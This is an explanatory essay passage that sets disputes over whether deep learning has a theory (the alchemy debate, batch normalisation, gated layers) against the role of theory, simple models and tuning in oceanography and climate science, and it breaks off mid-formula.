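# Does deep learning lack a general theory, and what would count as one?

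## The claim that deep learning has no theory

Deep learning makes software by adjusting numbers rather than writing rules. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with anywhere from a handful to trillions of adjustable numbers. They feed it examples, and a fixed procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are made this way, as are most systems that recognise images or speech. It is much less clear why the method works so well. For about a decade, researchers have complained that the field advances by trial and error and has no theory behind it, or at least none like the theory that oceanographers and climate scientists use.

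In a 2023 exchange with VentureBeat, a technology news site, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert contrasted large language models with dams. He argued that an engineer can build a dam to block a stream or a river, or even to affect ocean currents, and know what good engineering requires at any of these scales "because the basic dynamics are captured by theory". Large language models, in his view, lack such a theory and are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". Judging whether he is right requires knowing what happens when a network trains.

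### How training works

A training run has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the layout of the arithmetic. In a typical layer the network multiplies its input numbers by weights (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The data are examples, such as pictures with labels or passages of text whose next word the network has to predict. The task comes down to a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The learning rule fixes how the weights change in response:

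$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows. Gradient descent subtracts it to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step and often use refinements of the same basic rule.

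A network with a single weight $w$ that multiplies its input can be trained on one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 10. The loss is the squared error, $(2w - 10)^2$. If $w$ starts at 3, the output is 6, the loss is 16 and the gradient is $2 \times (6 - 10) \times 2 = -16$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is $3 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 3.8$, so the output rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 5, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step instead moves $w$ to 7.8 and raises the loss to 31.36, and every further step raises it again.

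The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training begins. Others are the number of layers, their width and the batch size. For the one-weight network, we can choose the learning rate using algebra. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - 8\eta$, so any learning rate between 0 and 0.25 works, and 0.125 hits the target in one step. This is a very small theory that predicts the outcome before training. For large networks, engineers have mostly had to find good settings by trying them.

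Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, intermediate result and gradient at every step, and can rerun the experiment with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and see complexity as the obstacle. Even very small networks present that obstacle. *AlgZoo*, a collection from ARC, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on small algorithmic tasks. ARC published them because they are still hard test cases for anyone who wants a full account of how a network works. So Gilbert's diagnosis, that the systems have outgrown the means of investigation, can't be the full explanation.

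### The alchemy dispute

The complaint got its best-known name, "alchemy", in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi compared the field's current practice with alchemy. He said people were building systems that govern health care and mediate public debate, and he wanted such systems to stand on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy", as reported by Synced (2017).

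Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, and that deep learning was likewise ordinary engineering running ahead of its theory. He agreed with most of Rahimi's point, writing that "our current theoretical tools haven't caught up with our practice", but unlike Rahimi he didn't see this as a reproach.

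Rahimi's talk asked for less than a grand theory of deep learning, despite his reputation. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that a newcomer could understand why a method worked without first training hundreds of networks. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", like a physicist's controlled experiments on a complex system. They also said they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that yields practical results, not as an insult.

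One argument in the addendum does explain why deep learning is hard to understand. Practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual methods can train it. A faster training method may then do worse on new data, because the architecture was selected to work with the slower one. If so, a network's success depends on its architecture and training method together, and a theory that treats them separately will be incomplete.

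The comparison to alchemy returned in May 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, likened training to "maybe alchemy or transmutation" in a talk, according to a transcript that VentureBeat obtained. His point differed from Rahimi's. He said that OpenAI had built a process that builds the network, rather than the network itself, and that the result was so mysterious that one could study it for years. LeCun was still defending "bona fide engineering and empirical science" against people who expected magic from theory.

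Simon and colleagues believe that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, but by 2026 even they conceded that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, again described the field's experiments as "alchemical" in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen accepted the results but was concerned that the field had achieved reliable performance without the scientific understanding that usually comes with it.

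### An explanation that failed

Batch normalisation had a section of its own in Rahimi's talk, and it shows what the dispute is about better than any metaphor. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique together with a reason for it. Each layer of a network trains on the outputs of the layers below. Those layers change with every step too, so the layer is forever adapting to inputs whose distribution has just moved. Ioffe and Szegedy named this movement internal covariate shift and set out to reduce it. For each unit in a layer, they took its values $x$ over the current batch of examples, subtracted the mean $\mu$ and divided by the standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

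$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

Batch normalisation turns values of 2, 4 and 6 into roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then rescales and shifts the result by two learned numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so that the normalisation does not limit what the layer can compute. With this method, a leading image classifier of the day reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Batch normalisation soon became a default, and the explanation for why it worked spread with it.

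Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a common collection of small pictures: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs were less stable than in the network without normalisation. If batch normalisation sped up training by stabilising inputs, the noisy version should have lost that advantage. Instead, it trained almost as well as the version with normalisation and no noise, and much better than the version without normalisation. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without normalisation stopped it from training altogether.

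They also tested a more charitable reading of the original idea, in which the shift that matters is how much a layer's *gradient* changes after the layers below it are updated. By that measure, the normalised networks often had more internal covariate shift than the plain ones. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the plain version had almost none, while the normalised version's gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated. The normalised networks still reached much better accuracy and loss.

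Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less between nearby settings of the weights. The one-weight network above went wrong at a learning rate of 0.3 because the gradient had changed too much by the end of the step. A smoother loss makes longer steps safe. They proved a version of this under simplifying conditions and also tested it by measurement. Early in training, the plain network's gradients varied along a step by nearly a hundred times as much as the normalised network's. Other normalisation methods, which do not keep the distribution of the inputs steady, smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well as batch normalisation did.

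This work refutes the old explanation more convincingly than it supports the new one. The noise experiment puts the supposed harm back and the benefit remains, which is a clear refutation, though only on small image networks. The evidence for smoothness is mostly that it occurs alongside fast training. Within months, *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) raised the possibility that some of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length of a layer's weight vector separately from its direction. Engineers had not needed the right explanation to use batch normalization, and it kept working for them after the one they had turned out to be wrong.

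In 2018, some researchers argued that this pattern was harmful. They complained that papers reported improvements without explaining them, and that empirical rigour was not keeping up with the pace of new results. They gave examples of progress slowing as a result, and partly blamed the field's incentives.

Other papers report improvements without explaining them. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested new layers for the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and ended without explaining why they worked: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by another matrix. Shazeer's gated layers compute two such products from the same input and multiply them together, number by number, before the final matrix. He made the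 gated layers a third narrower to keep the amount of computation and the number of weights the same. On text held back from training, the loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with the variant called SwiGLU. Results on language tasks were noisier but mostly improved too.

The remark was a joke, but it was also honest. Gated layers are now widespread in open large language models, yet six years passed before Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived part of an answer in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They studied two-layer networks in the limit of very wide layers, where the mathematics is tractable. In that limit, the speed of training depends on a condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. The matrix records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In the worst case each step multiplies the loss by $1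 - 1/\kappa$, so the loss is guaranteed to fall by at least 1% per step when $\kappa$ is 100 and by at least 10% when it is 10. For $n$ random examples with $d$ input numbers each, they found that $\kappa$ grows like $n/d$ in the ordinary network but only like $n/d^2$ in the gated one.

So gating should speed up training. In experiments on larger networks, including GPT-2, Lyu and colleagues found that it did little else. At equal training loss, gated and ordinary networks had about the same gap between performance on training data and on new data. Shazeer's figures loosely fit faster early progress, with SwiGLU's lead over the ordinary layer shrinking from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 after 524,288. But he trained each full-length version only once. The derivation does explain a simplified case, with random inputs and two layers, but that is far from a language model, and the explanation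 came after engineers had already chosen gating.

### Four different claims

People who say that deep learning has no theory may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to another:

1. There are no governing equations, that is, equations that fix how the system changes from one moment to the next.
2. Nobody can explain why trained networks succeed.
3. Nobody can predict how a network will turn out before building it.
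4. No single theory covers the whole subject.

The claim about governing equations is false, because the update rule is one. Given the architecture, the data, the starting weights and the order of the batches, it determines every later state of the network, up to rounding error. Nguyen points out that deep learning is better off here than the physical sciences, where a mathematical description is separate from the material it describes and may not match it. A network is itself mathematics and code. The equations do not explain the data, since nobody has a simple mathematical description of photographs or English prose. They are also of limited use for prediction, since the obvious way to solve them is to run the training whose outcome one wanted to predict.

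The other three claims need evidence. Batch normalisation and gated layers suggest that explanations of why techniques work tend to come late and piecemeal, and that a plausible explanation can survive for years because nothing in practice depends on it. But these are only two techniques, and neither settles the larger puzzle of why networks do well on examples they weren't trained on.

Gilbert's dam example is about prediction. An engineer with a good theory can work out what a large dam needs without building it first. That is a reasonable thing to demand of a theory, although his history is shaky, since people built dams long before they had a theory of fluids. The algebra for the one-weight network makes this kind of prediction on a tiny scale. For real networks, Nguyen accepts that some things are predictable, such as that more computation tends to improve performance and that a network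 retrained on new data tends to forget the old. But he thinks such predictions rarely extend beyond closely related settings.

A single theory of everything in the field is the most demanding of the four, and Simon and colleagues agree that no unified framework exists yet. Nguyen's standard is gravity, which is the same on the Earth's surface as in the Moon's orbit. Deep learning could fail to meet that standard and still have explanations and predictions. A measured regularity can support good predictions even if nobody knows why it holds, and the account of gated layers explains something that had already been observed.

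## What theory does in oceanography and climate science

Oceanographers and climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth a hundred times and change one setting each time, as researchers can with a neural network. Their sciences, which serve as the standard for deep learning, are therefore not mainly experimental. David Ferreira, an oceanographer at the University of Reading, writes in *Why should we keep working on theory and fluid dynamics in climate sciences?* (2024) that his field obviously cannot test its understanding on the real ocean. Researchers in both fields observe the one system they have, simulate it on computers, and use theory to connect the observations with the simulations.

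Laboratory work plays a small part. It supplies basic data, such as how strongly each gas absorbs infrared radiation. A rotating tank can also imitate some ocean currents, but the imitation is delicate. Von Arx, who built rotating laboratory models of the oceans, recalled that when the water moved one and a half to two times too fast for the tank's rotation, the currents crowded unrealistically westward. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate theorist Isaac Held calls laboratory fluids valuable and underused but says they cannot address the field's hardest problems. Scientists can also study the atmospheres of other planets, but few are within reach and each has its own peculiarities.

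### Equations, and which terms matter

The theory starts from governing equations, which apply Newton's second law and the conservation of mass and energy to every small parcel of water or air. For the ocean they are, in a common simplified form:

$$\frac{D\mathbf{u}}{Dt} + f\,\mathbf{k}\times\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \mathbf{F}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0, \qquad \frac{DT}{Dt} = Q$$

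The first equation describes how a parcel's horizontal velocity $\mathbf{u}$ changes because of differences in pressure $p$, friction and wind (together $\mathbf{F}$), and the Earth's rotation. The term with $f$ is the Coriolis effect, which deflects moving water to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern ($\mathbf{k}$ is an arrow pointing up). Its strength is $f = 2\Omega\sin\varphi$, where $\Omega$ is the Earth's rate of rotation and $\varphi$ the latitude, so it is zero at the equator and greatest at the poles. The second equation means that water flowing into a region has to flow out again, with $\mathbf{v}$ the velocity in all three dimensions. The third means that a parcel's temperature $T$ changes only through heating and mixing, $Q$.

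These equations are more general than theorists need, since they describe sound waves as well as the Gulf Stream. The meteorologist Jule Charney complained in 1948 that such generality was "a serious defect", as Geoffrey Vallis recounts in *Geophysical Fluid Dynamics* (2016). Theorists simplify the equations through scale analysis, in which they use typical values to estimate the size of each term and then drop the small ones.

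For the momentum equation, the most useful comparison is between the acceleration of the water and the Coriolis term. If the current has a typical speed $U$ and varies over a typical distance $L$, the acceleration is about $U^2/L$ and the Coriolis term about $fU$. Their ratio is the Rossby number:

$$Ro = \frac{U}{fL}$$

In the middle of an ocean, $U$ is about 0.1 metres per second and $L$ about 1,000 kilometres. At 30 degrees north, $f$ is $7.3\times10^{-5}$ per second. The Rossby number is then about 0.001, so we can ignore the acceleration, which is about a thousandth of the Coriolis term. Friction matters mainly near the surface, the sea floor and the coasts. Elsewhere only the Coriolis and pressure terms remain, so they have to balance. Water in this geostrophic balance flows along lines of equal pressure instead of from high pressure to low.

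The same arithmetic shows where the simplification fails. In a bath, with the same speed over one metre, the Rossby number is about 1,400, so the Earth's rotation is irrelevant. The Gulf Stream is roughly 100 kilometres wide and moves at up to 2 metres per second, which gives a Rossby number of about 0.3. An oceanographer knows before measuring anything that the simple balance, though good in the open ocean, will be poor in the Gulf Stream.

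Weather forecasting depended on this kind of simplification. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather from nearly complete equations and failed badly, in part because the equations produced fast waves that have little to do with the weather. Charney's reduced equations leave out those waves and follow a single quantity from which forecasters can calculate the winds and temperatures. Vallis thinks numerical forecasting might never have got started without Charney's equations, although forecasters returned to fuller equations in the 1960s, once they could handle them.

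Charney and, independently, Eric Eady also used reduced equations to derive a theory of how storms outside the tropics develop. In its simplest version, which treats the atmosphere as two layers, the fastest-growing disturbance grows at about $0.41\,U/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a length set by the Earth's rotation and by how strongly the air is layered. With winds ($U$) of 10 metres per second and $\ell$ of 1,000 kilometres, a disturbance multiplies by 2.7 in about three days, which is roughly how quickly real storms develop. The theory does not predict particular storms, but modellers can use it to work out how fine a grid they need for storms, or the ocean's much smaller eddies, to appear in a simulation.

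### A transport worked out on paper

Each subtropical ocean contains a gyre, a basin-wide loop of currents. The North Pacific gyre runs clockwise between about 10 and 40 degrees north. Westerly winds blow over its northern side, and trade winds blow the other way over its southern side.

The wind moves a surface layer of the ocean less than 100 metres thick. Because of the Coriolis effect, the layer's overall transport is at right angles to the wind, to the right in the northern hemisphere. There, the westerlies move water south and the trade winds move it north, so water piles up between them and sinks.

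Below the surface layer, the flow is geostrophic. The oceanographer Henry Stommel described the consequences without mathematics in *A survey of ocean current theory* (1957). As a current flows towards the equator between two lines of equal pressure, the Coriolis effect weakens, so it takes a faster flow to balance the same pressure difference, and the current carries more and more water. In the middle of the gyre, the extra water comes from above, and the deep water drifts south at the rate needed to absorb it.

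Harald Sverdrup had put this into an equation in 1947:

$$\beta V = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{curl}\,\tau$$

Here $V$ is the northward flow per metre of basin width, summed from the surface to the depth where the motion dies out. The wind stress $\tau$ is the force of the wind on each square metre of water, and its curl measures how strongly the wind pattern tends to spin the water. The rate at which $f$ increases towards the north is $\beta$. Summing over depth removes the details of the ocean's layering from the equation.

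A typical curl in the subtropics is about $10^{-7}$ newtons per cubic metre, and its sign makes the flow southward. Water's density is about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and $\beta$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$ per metre per second. Dividing the curl by the product of density and $\beta$ gives 5 square metres per second, meaning that 5 cubic metres of water move south each second for every metre of width. If the upper kilometre carries all of it, the drift is half a centimetre per second, which would be hard to notice from a ship. Over a basin 6,000 kilometres wide, the flow totals 30 million cubic metres per second.

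That water has to return north. In the North Atlantic it returns along the western side, in a current that passes between Florida and the Bahamas before becoming the Gulf Stream. In *Florida Current transport observations reveal four decades of steady state*, Volkov, Smith and colleagues (2024) put the average flow there at 31.8 million cubic metres per second for 2000–2023.

The match is closer than the calculation justifies. The inputs are round numbers, and the wind accounts for only some of the 31.8 million, because the Florida Current also carries part of the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm water moves north near the surface and cold water returns at depth. Even so, the calculation gets the right order of magnitude from the wind, the density of water and the shape and rotation of the Earth, without using any measurement of the current.

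Measuring the current also requires theory. Seawater moving through the Earth's magnetic field produces a voltage, about 1.25 volts on average, in a telecommunications cable on the sea floor, and oceanographers convert the voltage into a flow. From 2000 to 2023, this record appeared to show the current weakening by 0.7 million cubic metres per second per decade. But the vertical part of the magnetic field had also weakened by about 9%, which explained 0.12 volts of the signal's 0.14-volt drop. When Volkov and colleagues corrected for this, the trend disappeared.

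### Why the strong current is in the west

Sverdrup's equation cannot hold across a whole ocean, because it predicts southward flow at every point along a line of latitude, and in a steady ocean as much water must flow north as south. Sverdrup began his calculation at the eastern coast and worked westward, but Stommel pointed out that Sverdrup had not explained why it had to start there or what happened on the western side.

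Stommel had answered both questions in 1948, in *The westward intensification of wind-driven ocean currents*. He modeled the ocean as a rectangular box of uniform depth and density, with a simple wind on top and friction at the bottom proportional to the water's speed. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Western Boundary Currents* lists the three cases he solved. The gyre was symmetrical both without rotation and with the same rotation everywhere. When the Coriolis effect varied with latitude, as it does on a sphere, the flow crowded into a narrow current on the western side.

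The reason is visible in the equation for the water's local spin, $\zeta$, which is positive when the spin is anticlockwise:

$$\beta v = \frac{1}{\rho H}\,\mathrm{curl}\,\tau - R\zeta$$

In this equation, $v$ is the northward speed, $H$ the depth and $R$ the strength of the friction. If $\beta$ is zero, the left side is zero and friction has to cancel the wind's spin locally. A wind that is uniform from coast to coast then produces a gyre that is the same on both sides. If $\beta$ is not zero, the left side can balance the wind over most of the basin, which is Sverdrup's result.

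The return current is narrow and fast, so the wind term is negligible and $\beta v = -R\zeta$. The water flows north, which makes the left side positive, so its spin $\zeta$ must be negative, or clockwise. If the current runs along the western coast, it is fastest at the coast and slower further out, and a small paddle wheel floating in it would turn clockwise, as required. Along the eastern coast, the fast water would be on the other side of the wheel and would turn it anticlockwise. The two sides of the equation would then have opposite signs, so no such current can exist.

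The equation also gives the current a width of about $R/\beta$. If friction takes around twelve days to damp the spin, $R$ is $10^{-6}$ per second and the width is 50 kilometres. This part of the theory is weaker, because Stommel did not derive $R$ and his friction is a crude approximation of what happens in a real ocean.

However, the western position does not depend on the crude part. *Western boundary current theory*, course notes from the University of Hawaii Sea Level Center, describes three later arguments for the same conclusion. In 1950 Walter Munk used sideways friction between neighbouring streams of water. Charney and George Morgan found that the current might need no friction, at least where it forms. In 1965 Joseph Pedlosky showed that when the wind changes, the large, fast waves that carry the ocean's response across the basin take their energy westward. All of these arguments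 depend on $\beta$. The notes recommend Pedlosky's as the most fundamental and warn against applying Stommel's and Munk's directly to the ocean.

Ferreira's essay contrasts this with a simpler account that a colleague gave him, in which the westerlies push one side of the ocean and the trade winds push the other, so the ocean turns like a plate. The correlation behind this account is real, since all subtropical gyres turn the way their winds push. But a plate turns symmetrically, so the account doesn't explain the narrow western current. The correlation also doesn't predict what would happen on a different planet or over a different sea floor.

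Ferreira tested Stommel's theory with a numerical model of a square ocean. When he set $\beta$ to zero and left the winds unchanged, the western current disappeared and the water flowed in circles. He then tilted the sea floor. If the ocean gets deeper towards the north, water drifting south enters shallower regions, which partly cancels the effect of $\beta$. The water must then drift faster to absorb the same supply from above, so the gyre should be stronger. The opposite slope should weaken it. Both predictions were correct. These tests used a simulation rather than the real ocean, but the simulation solves more complete equations than those used to make the predictions.

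Stommel and Arnold Arons also applied their theory to the deep ocean, which oceanographers had hardly measured, and reasoned that it should have narrow western currents of its own. John Swallow and Valentine Worthington looked for these currents using floats designed to drift at a chosen depth, and found one in the western Atlantic flowing in the opposite direction to the Gulf Stream. The University of Exeter's annotated list, *Classic and Historical Papers on Large-Scale Ocean Circulation*, describes this as the theory's great success. It also describes the theory as at best a partial description of the deep circulation, since several of its other predictions have found less support.

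### The temperature of the Earth

Climate theory has a calculation that is even shorter. A planet warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

$$\frac{S(1-\alpha)}{4} = \sigma T^4$$

Sunlight reaches the Earth with an intensity $S$ of 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects a fraction $\alpha$ of about 0.3. The globe's surface is four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun, so dividing the remaining sunlight by 4 gives an average of 238 watts per square metre. A warm body at temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$, where $\sigma = 5.67\times10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting this equal to the absorbed sunlight gives a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

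The missing 33 degrees come from the greenhouse effect. A surface at 288 kelvin radiates 390 watts per square metre, but only 238 leave the planet. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb much of this infrared radiation and send part of it back down. The simplest way to model them is as a single layer of air that lets sunlight through and absorbs all infrared. The layer radiates equally up and down, so the surface receives 238 watts from the Sun and another 238 from the layer, which brings it to 303 kelvin, 15 degrees too hot. A layer that absorbs only 78% of the infrared gives 288 kelvin, but that is tuning, because the only reason to choose 78% is that it gives the right answer.

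A better calculation takes height into account. Most of the radiation that escapes to space comes from air several kilometres up, where the temperature is close to 255 kelvin. Adding carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque, so the escaping radiation comes from higher, colder air, which emits less. The planet then warms until it again emits as much energy as it absorbs. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing energy by a little under 4 watts per square metre. According to the radiation law, each degree of warming near 255 kelvin restores about 3.8 watts per square metre, so the planet would warm by about one degree if nothing else changed.

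But other things do change. In *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the temperature of a single column of air representing the average of the whole Earth. They calculated the radiation at each level and used a simple rule for rising air. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the model mixed the air until it no longer did. They also kept the relative humidity constant, so warmer air held more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.4 °C. When they held the amount of water vapour constant instead, the surface warmed by only 1.3 °C.

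In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of long-term warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. A model of a single column of air, with fixed clouds and no oceans or ice sheets, gave a figure just below the likely range. It also predicted that the upper atmosphere would cool while the surface warmed, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both. Satellites and weather balloons have since observed the predicted pattern.

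According to Vallis, we know that the Earth will keep warming because of basic physics, rather than complicated models. The basic physics is much less useful for predicting how much it will warm. In 1979 a panel led by Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, and more than forty years of far more detailed modelling have narrowed that range only to the present one. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from how clouds respond to warming, which Manabe and Wetherald left out of their model.

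### Simple and comprehensive models

The largest climate models simulate the atmosphere and the ocean together, and use subgrid schemes to approximate processes too small for their grids. They contain over a million lines of code, and for most purposes they have surpassed calculations done on paper. Vallis, himself a theorist, writes that simulations now describe ocean currents far better than any theory that tries to predict them directly.

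Simulation has also sometimes come before explanation. In 1967 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that nobody had properly explained the westerly winds at the surface outside the tropics. An explanation based on how large atmospheric waves carry momentum came a few years later, when climate models were already reproducing those winds reasonably well. Theories of the ocean's overturning circulation also matured only after the first simulations of it. Even the sciences that critics contrast with deep learning therefore give some support to LeCun's argument that engineering tends to precede theory.

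Nobody fully understands even idealised nonlinear systems with only a few variables, so Held asks what it can mean to understand something as complex as the climate. He answers that people understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. To do this, they need a hierarchy of models, from very simple to comprehensive, and they need to know how the behaviour changes as they add or remove each main source of complexity. The energy balance model, the single-column model and the full climate model are steps in such a hierarchy.

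Held compares this with molecular biology. Biologists can work up from bacteria to fruit flies, mice and humans, and much of what they learn from the simpler organisms holds for the more complicated ones because they share an evolutionary history. Biologists also concentrated on a few species. Held argues that progress would have been much slower if each of them had studied a favourite insect. Climate scientists have no such natural series of climates, so they have to build their own and persuade one another to study the same few models for years.

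Held's candidate for the bacterium is a model from 1956 with two layers of air and no moisture. He also describes a model one step more complex, with moisture but no clouds, on a planet with a uniform surface. Its builders ran it with three different rules for rising moist air, and the band of tropical rain had a different structure under each. A researcher could easily lose such a difference among hundreds of others in a comprehensive model, but this model is simple enough that there are few other places to look for the cause.

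Held wrote that climate theory, despite exceptions in a few subfields, "has not, in my opinion, been very successful at hierarchy construction". He blamed theorists' habit, which he also saw in his own work, of adding detail to idealised models to compete with comprehensive ones. The resulting models are too elaborate for anyone else to adopt. Two or three people study each one, and nobody relates the findings to one another. He thought this made comprehensive models harder to improve. When two of them disagree, or one puts the tropical rain in the wrong place, someone who doesn't understand the model as a whole can only try one change after another.

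Vallis repeated the complaint in 2016, remarking that researchers discuss the hierarchy more often than they implement it. In *Why Idealized Models Are More Important Than Ever in Earth System Science*, Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) again called on climate scientists to put model hierarchies back at the centre of their work, and warned that simplified versions are becoming harder to maintain as the main models grow. In her editor's note on the paper, *As Simple as Possible* (2025), Susan Trumbore names simulations with grids of about a kilometre and machine learning as two recent causes of that growth.

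Ferreira gives a recent example of what the simpler models in the hierarchy can do. Climate models that predict a larger loss of Arctic sea ice also predict that the ocean will carry more heat into the Arctic, as one might expect. But models in which the *atmosphere* carries more heat there tend to predict relatively less ice loss. Researchers had known about these correlations for decades but could only speculate about the reasons. In 2019, Jake Aylmer, then a first-year doctoral student, began with a climate model simple enough to solve on paper. By 2024, he and his colleagues had a theory that quantitatively predicts the behaviour of the large models.

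## Where climate models are tuned and where forecasts do without equations

Large climate models rest only partly on the kind of theory that Stommel and Charney worked out. The models calculate winds and currents from Newton's laws, but for clouds, snow and small ocean eddies they use approximate rules, whose constants people adjust until the simulated climate looks right. In weather forecasting, neural networks that contain no equations of motion now beat the best physics-based systems on many measures. It is therefore too simple to describe deep learning as a craft without a theory, in contrast to sciences that have one.

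### Processes smaller than the grid

A climate model divides the air and the ocean into cells and calculates one value of wind, temperature and humidity for each. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual grid spacing as 25 to 300 kilometres. Much of what matters to the climate happens at smaller scales. *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) puts the scale of thunderstorms at roughly 10 kilometres and that of the overturning air that makes low clouds at about 1 kilometre. Ocean eddies typically shrink from about 100 kilometres near the equator to a kilometre or less near coasts and towards the poles.

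Modellers can't leave these things out, because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, and eddies move heat through the ocean. The model has to estimate their effects from the average values in each cell. Slightly condensed, Balaji and colleagues' equation for the whole model is:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t} = R(x) + \sum_p M_p(x, \lambda_p) + F$$

Here $x$ is the state of the air and ocean, $R$ is the motion the grid can resolve, and $F$ is the outside influences, such as sunlight and added carbon dioxide. Each $M_p$ is a subgrid scheme with adjustable constants $\lambda_p$.

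Cloud cover is a good example. Air forms cloud when its relative humidity reaches 100%, but a cell with an average of 85% will usually contain some pockets that are wetter. A common scheme sets the cloudy fraction $C$ of the cell from the average humidity $h$ and a threshold $h_c$, at which the first cloud appears:

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{1-h_c}}$$

With $h$ at 85%, cloud covers 29% of the cell if the threshold is 70%, but only 13% if it is 80%. The right threshold depends on how unevenly humidity spreads through a cell of a particular size, so nobody can look it up as they could a property of air.

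A finer grid reduces the number of such schemes but doesn't eliminate them, because turbulence continues down to the scale of molecules, with no gap where a modeller could safely stop refining the grid. Balaji and colleagues compared conventional models with newer ones that have grids of a few kilometres and can simulate individual storms. Over the part of the South Atlantic they studied, the fine-grid models matched observations better on some quantities, but they disagreed with one another about low cloud as widely as the conventional models did.

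### Setting the constants

Of the 23 modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed in 2014, 22 said they adjusted constants to give their models desired properties. Developers tend to tune in stages. They may first tune a single scheme in one column of air, often against a much more detailed simulation of the same clouds. They then tune the whole atmosphere model using observed sea temperatures, and finally connect it to an ocean model and check that the climate doesn't drift.

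Modellers tune climate models mainly to get the right balance between incoming and outgoing energy at the top of the atmosphere. In the real, warming climate the two differ by only about 0.5 watts per square metre, which the ocean takes up. An error of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, but observers know that figure only to within several watts. An undetectable error in a model's clouds can therefore spoil its simulated temperature, so modellers can't avoid tuning.

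Several centres tune a constant that scales how fast ice crystals fall. Faster crystals thin the high clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared. Modellers look for a value at which both flows are close to the observed 240 watts per square metre. Other commonly tuned constants control how readily droplets turn into rain, how much surrounding air a rising cloud mixes in, and how bright snow and sea ice are.

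Once modellers have tuned a model to produce a realistic average temperature, that temperature is no longer evidence that the model is good. Other realistic features are still evidence, because tuning can't fix everything. For example, many models produce a second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific that doesn't exist, and modellers haven't been able to tune this error away.

The warming since the nineteenth century, about 1 °C, is a harder case. In the survey, 35% of centres rated it a very important or decisive target, while 30% said they wouldn't consider it at all during development. A simple formula shows what is at stake. With the signs arranged so that every term is positive, Hourdin and colleagues' approximation for the warming so far is:

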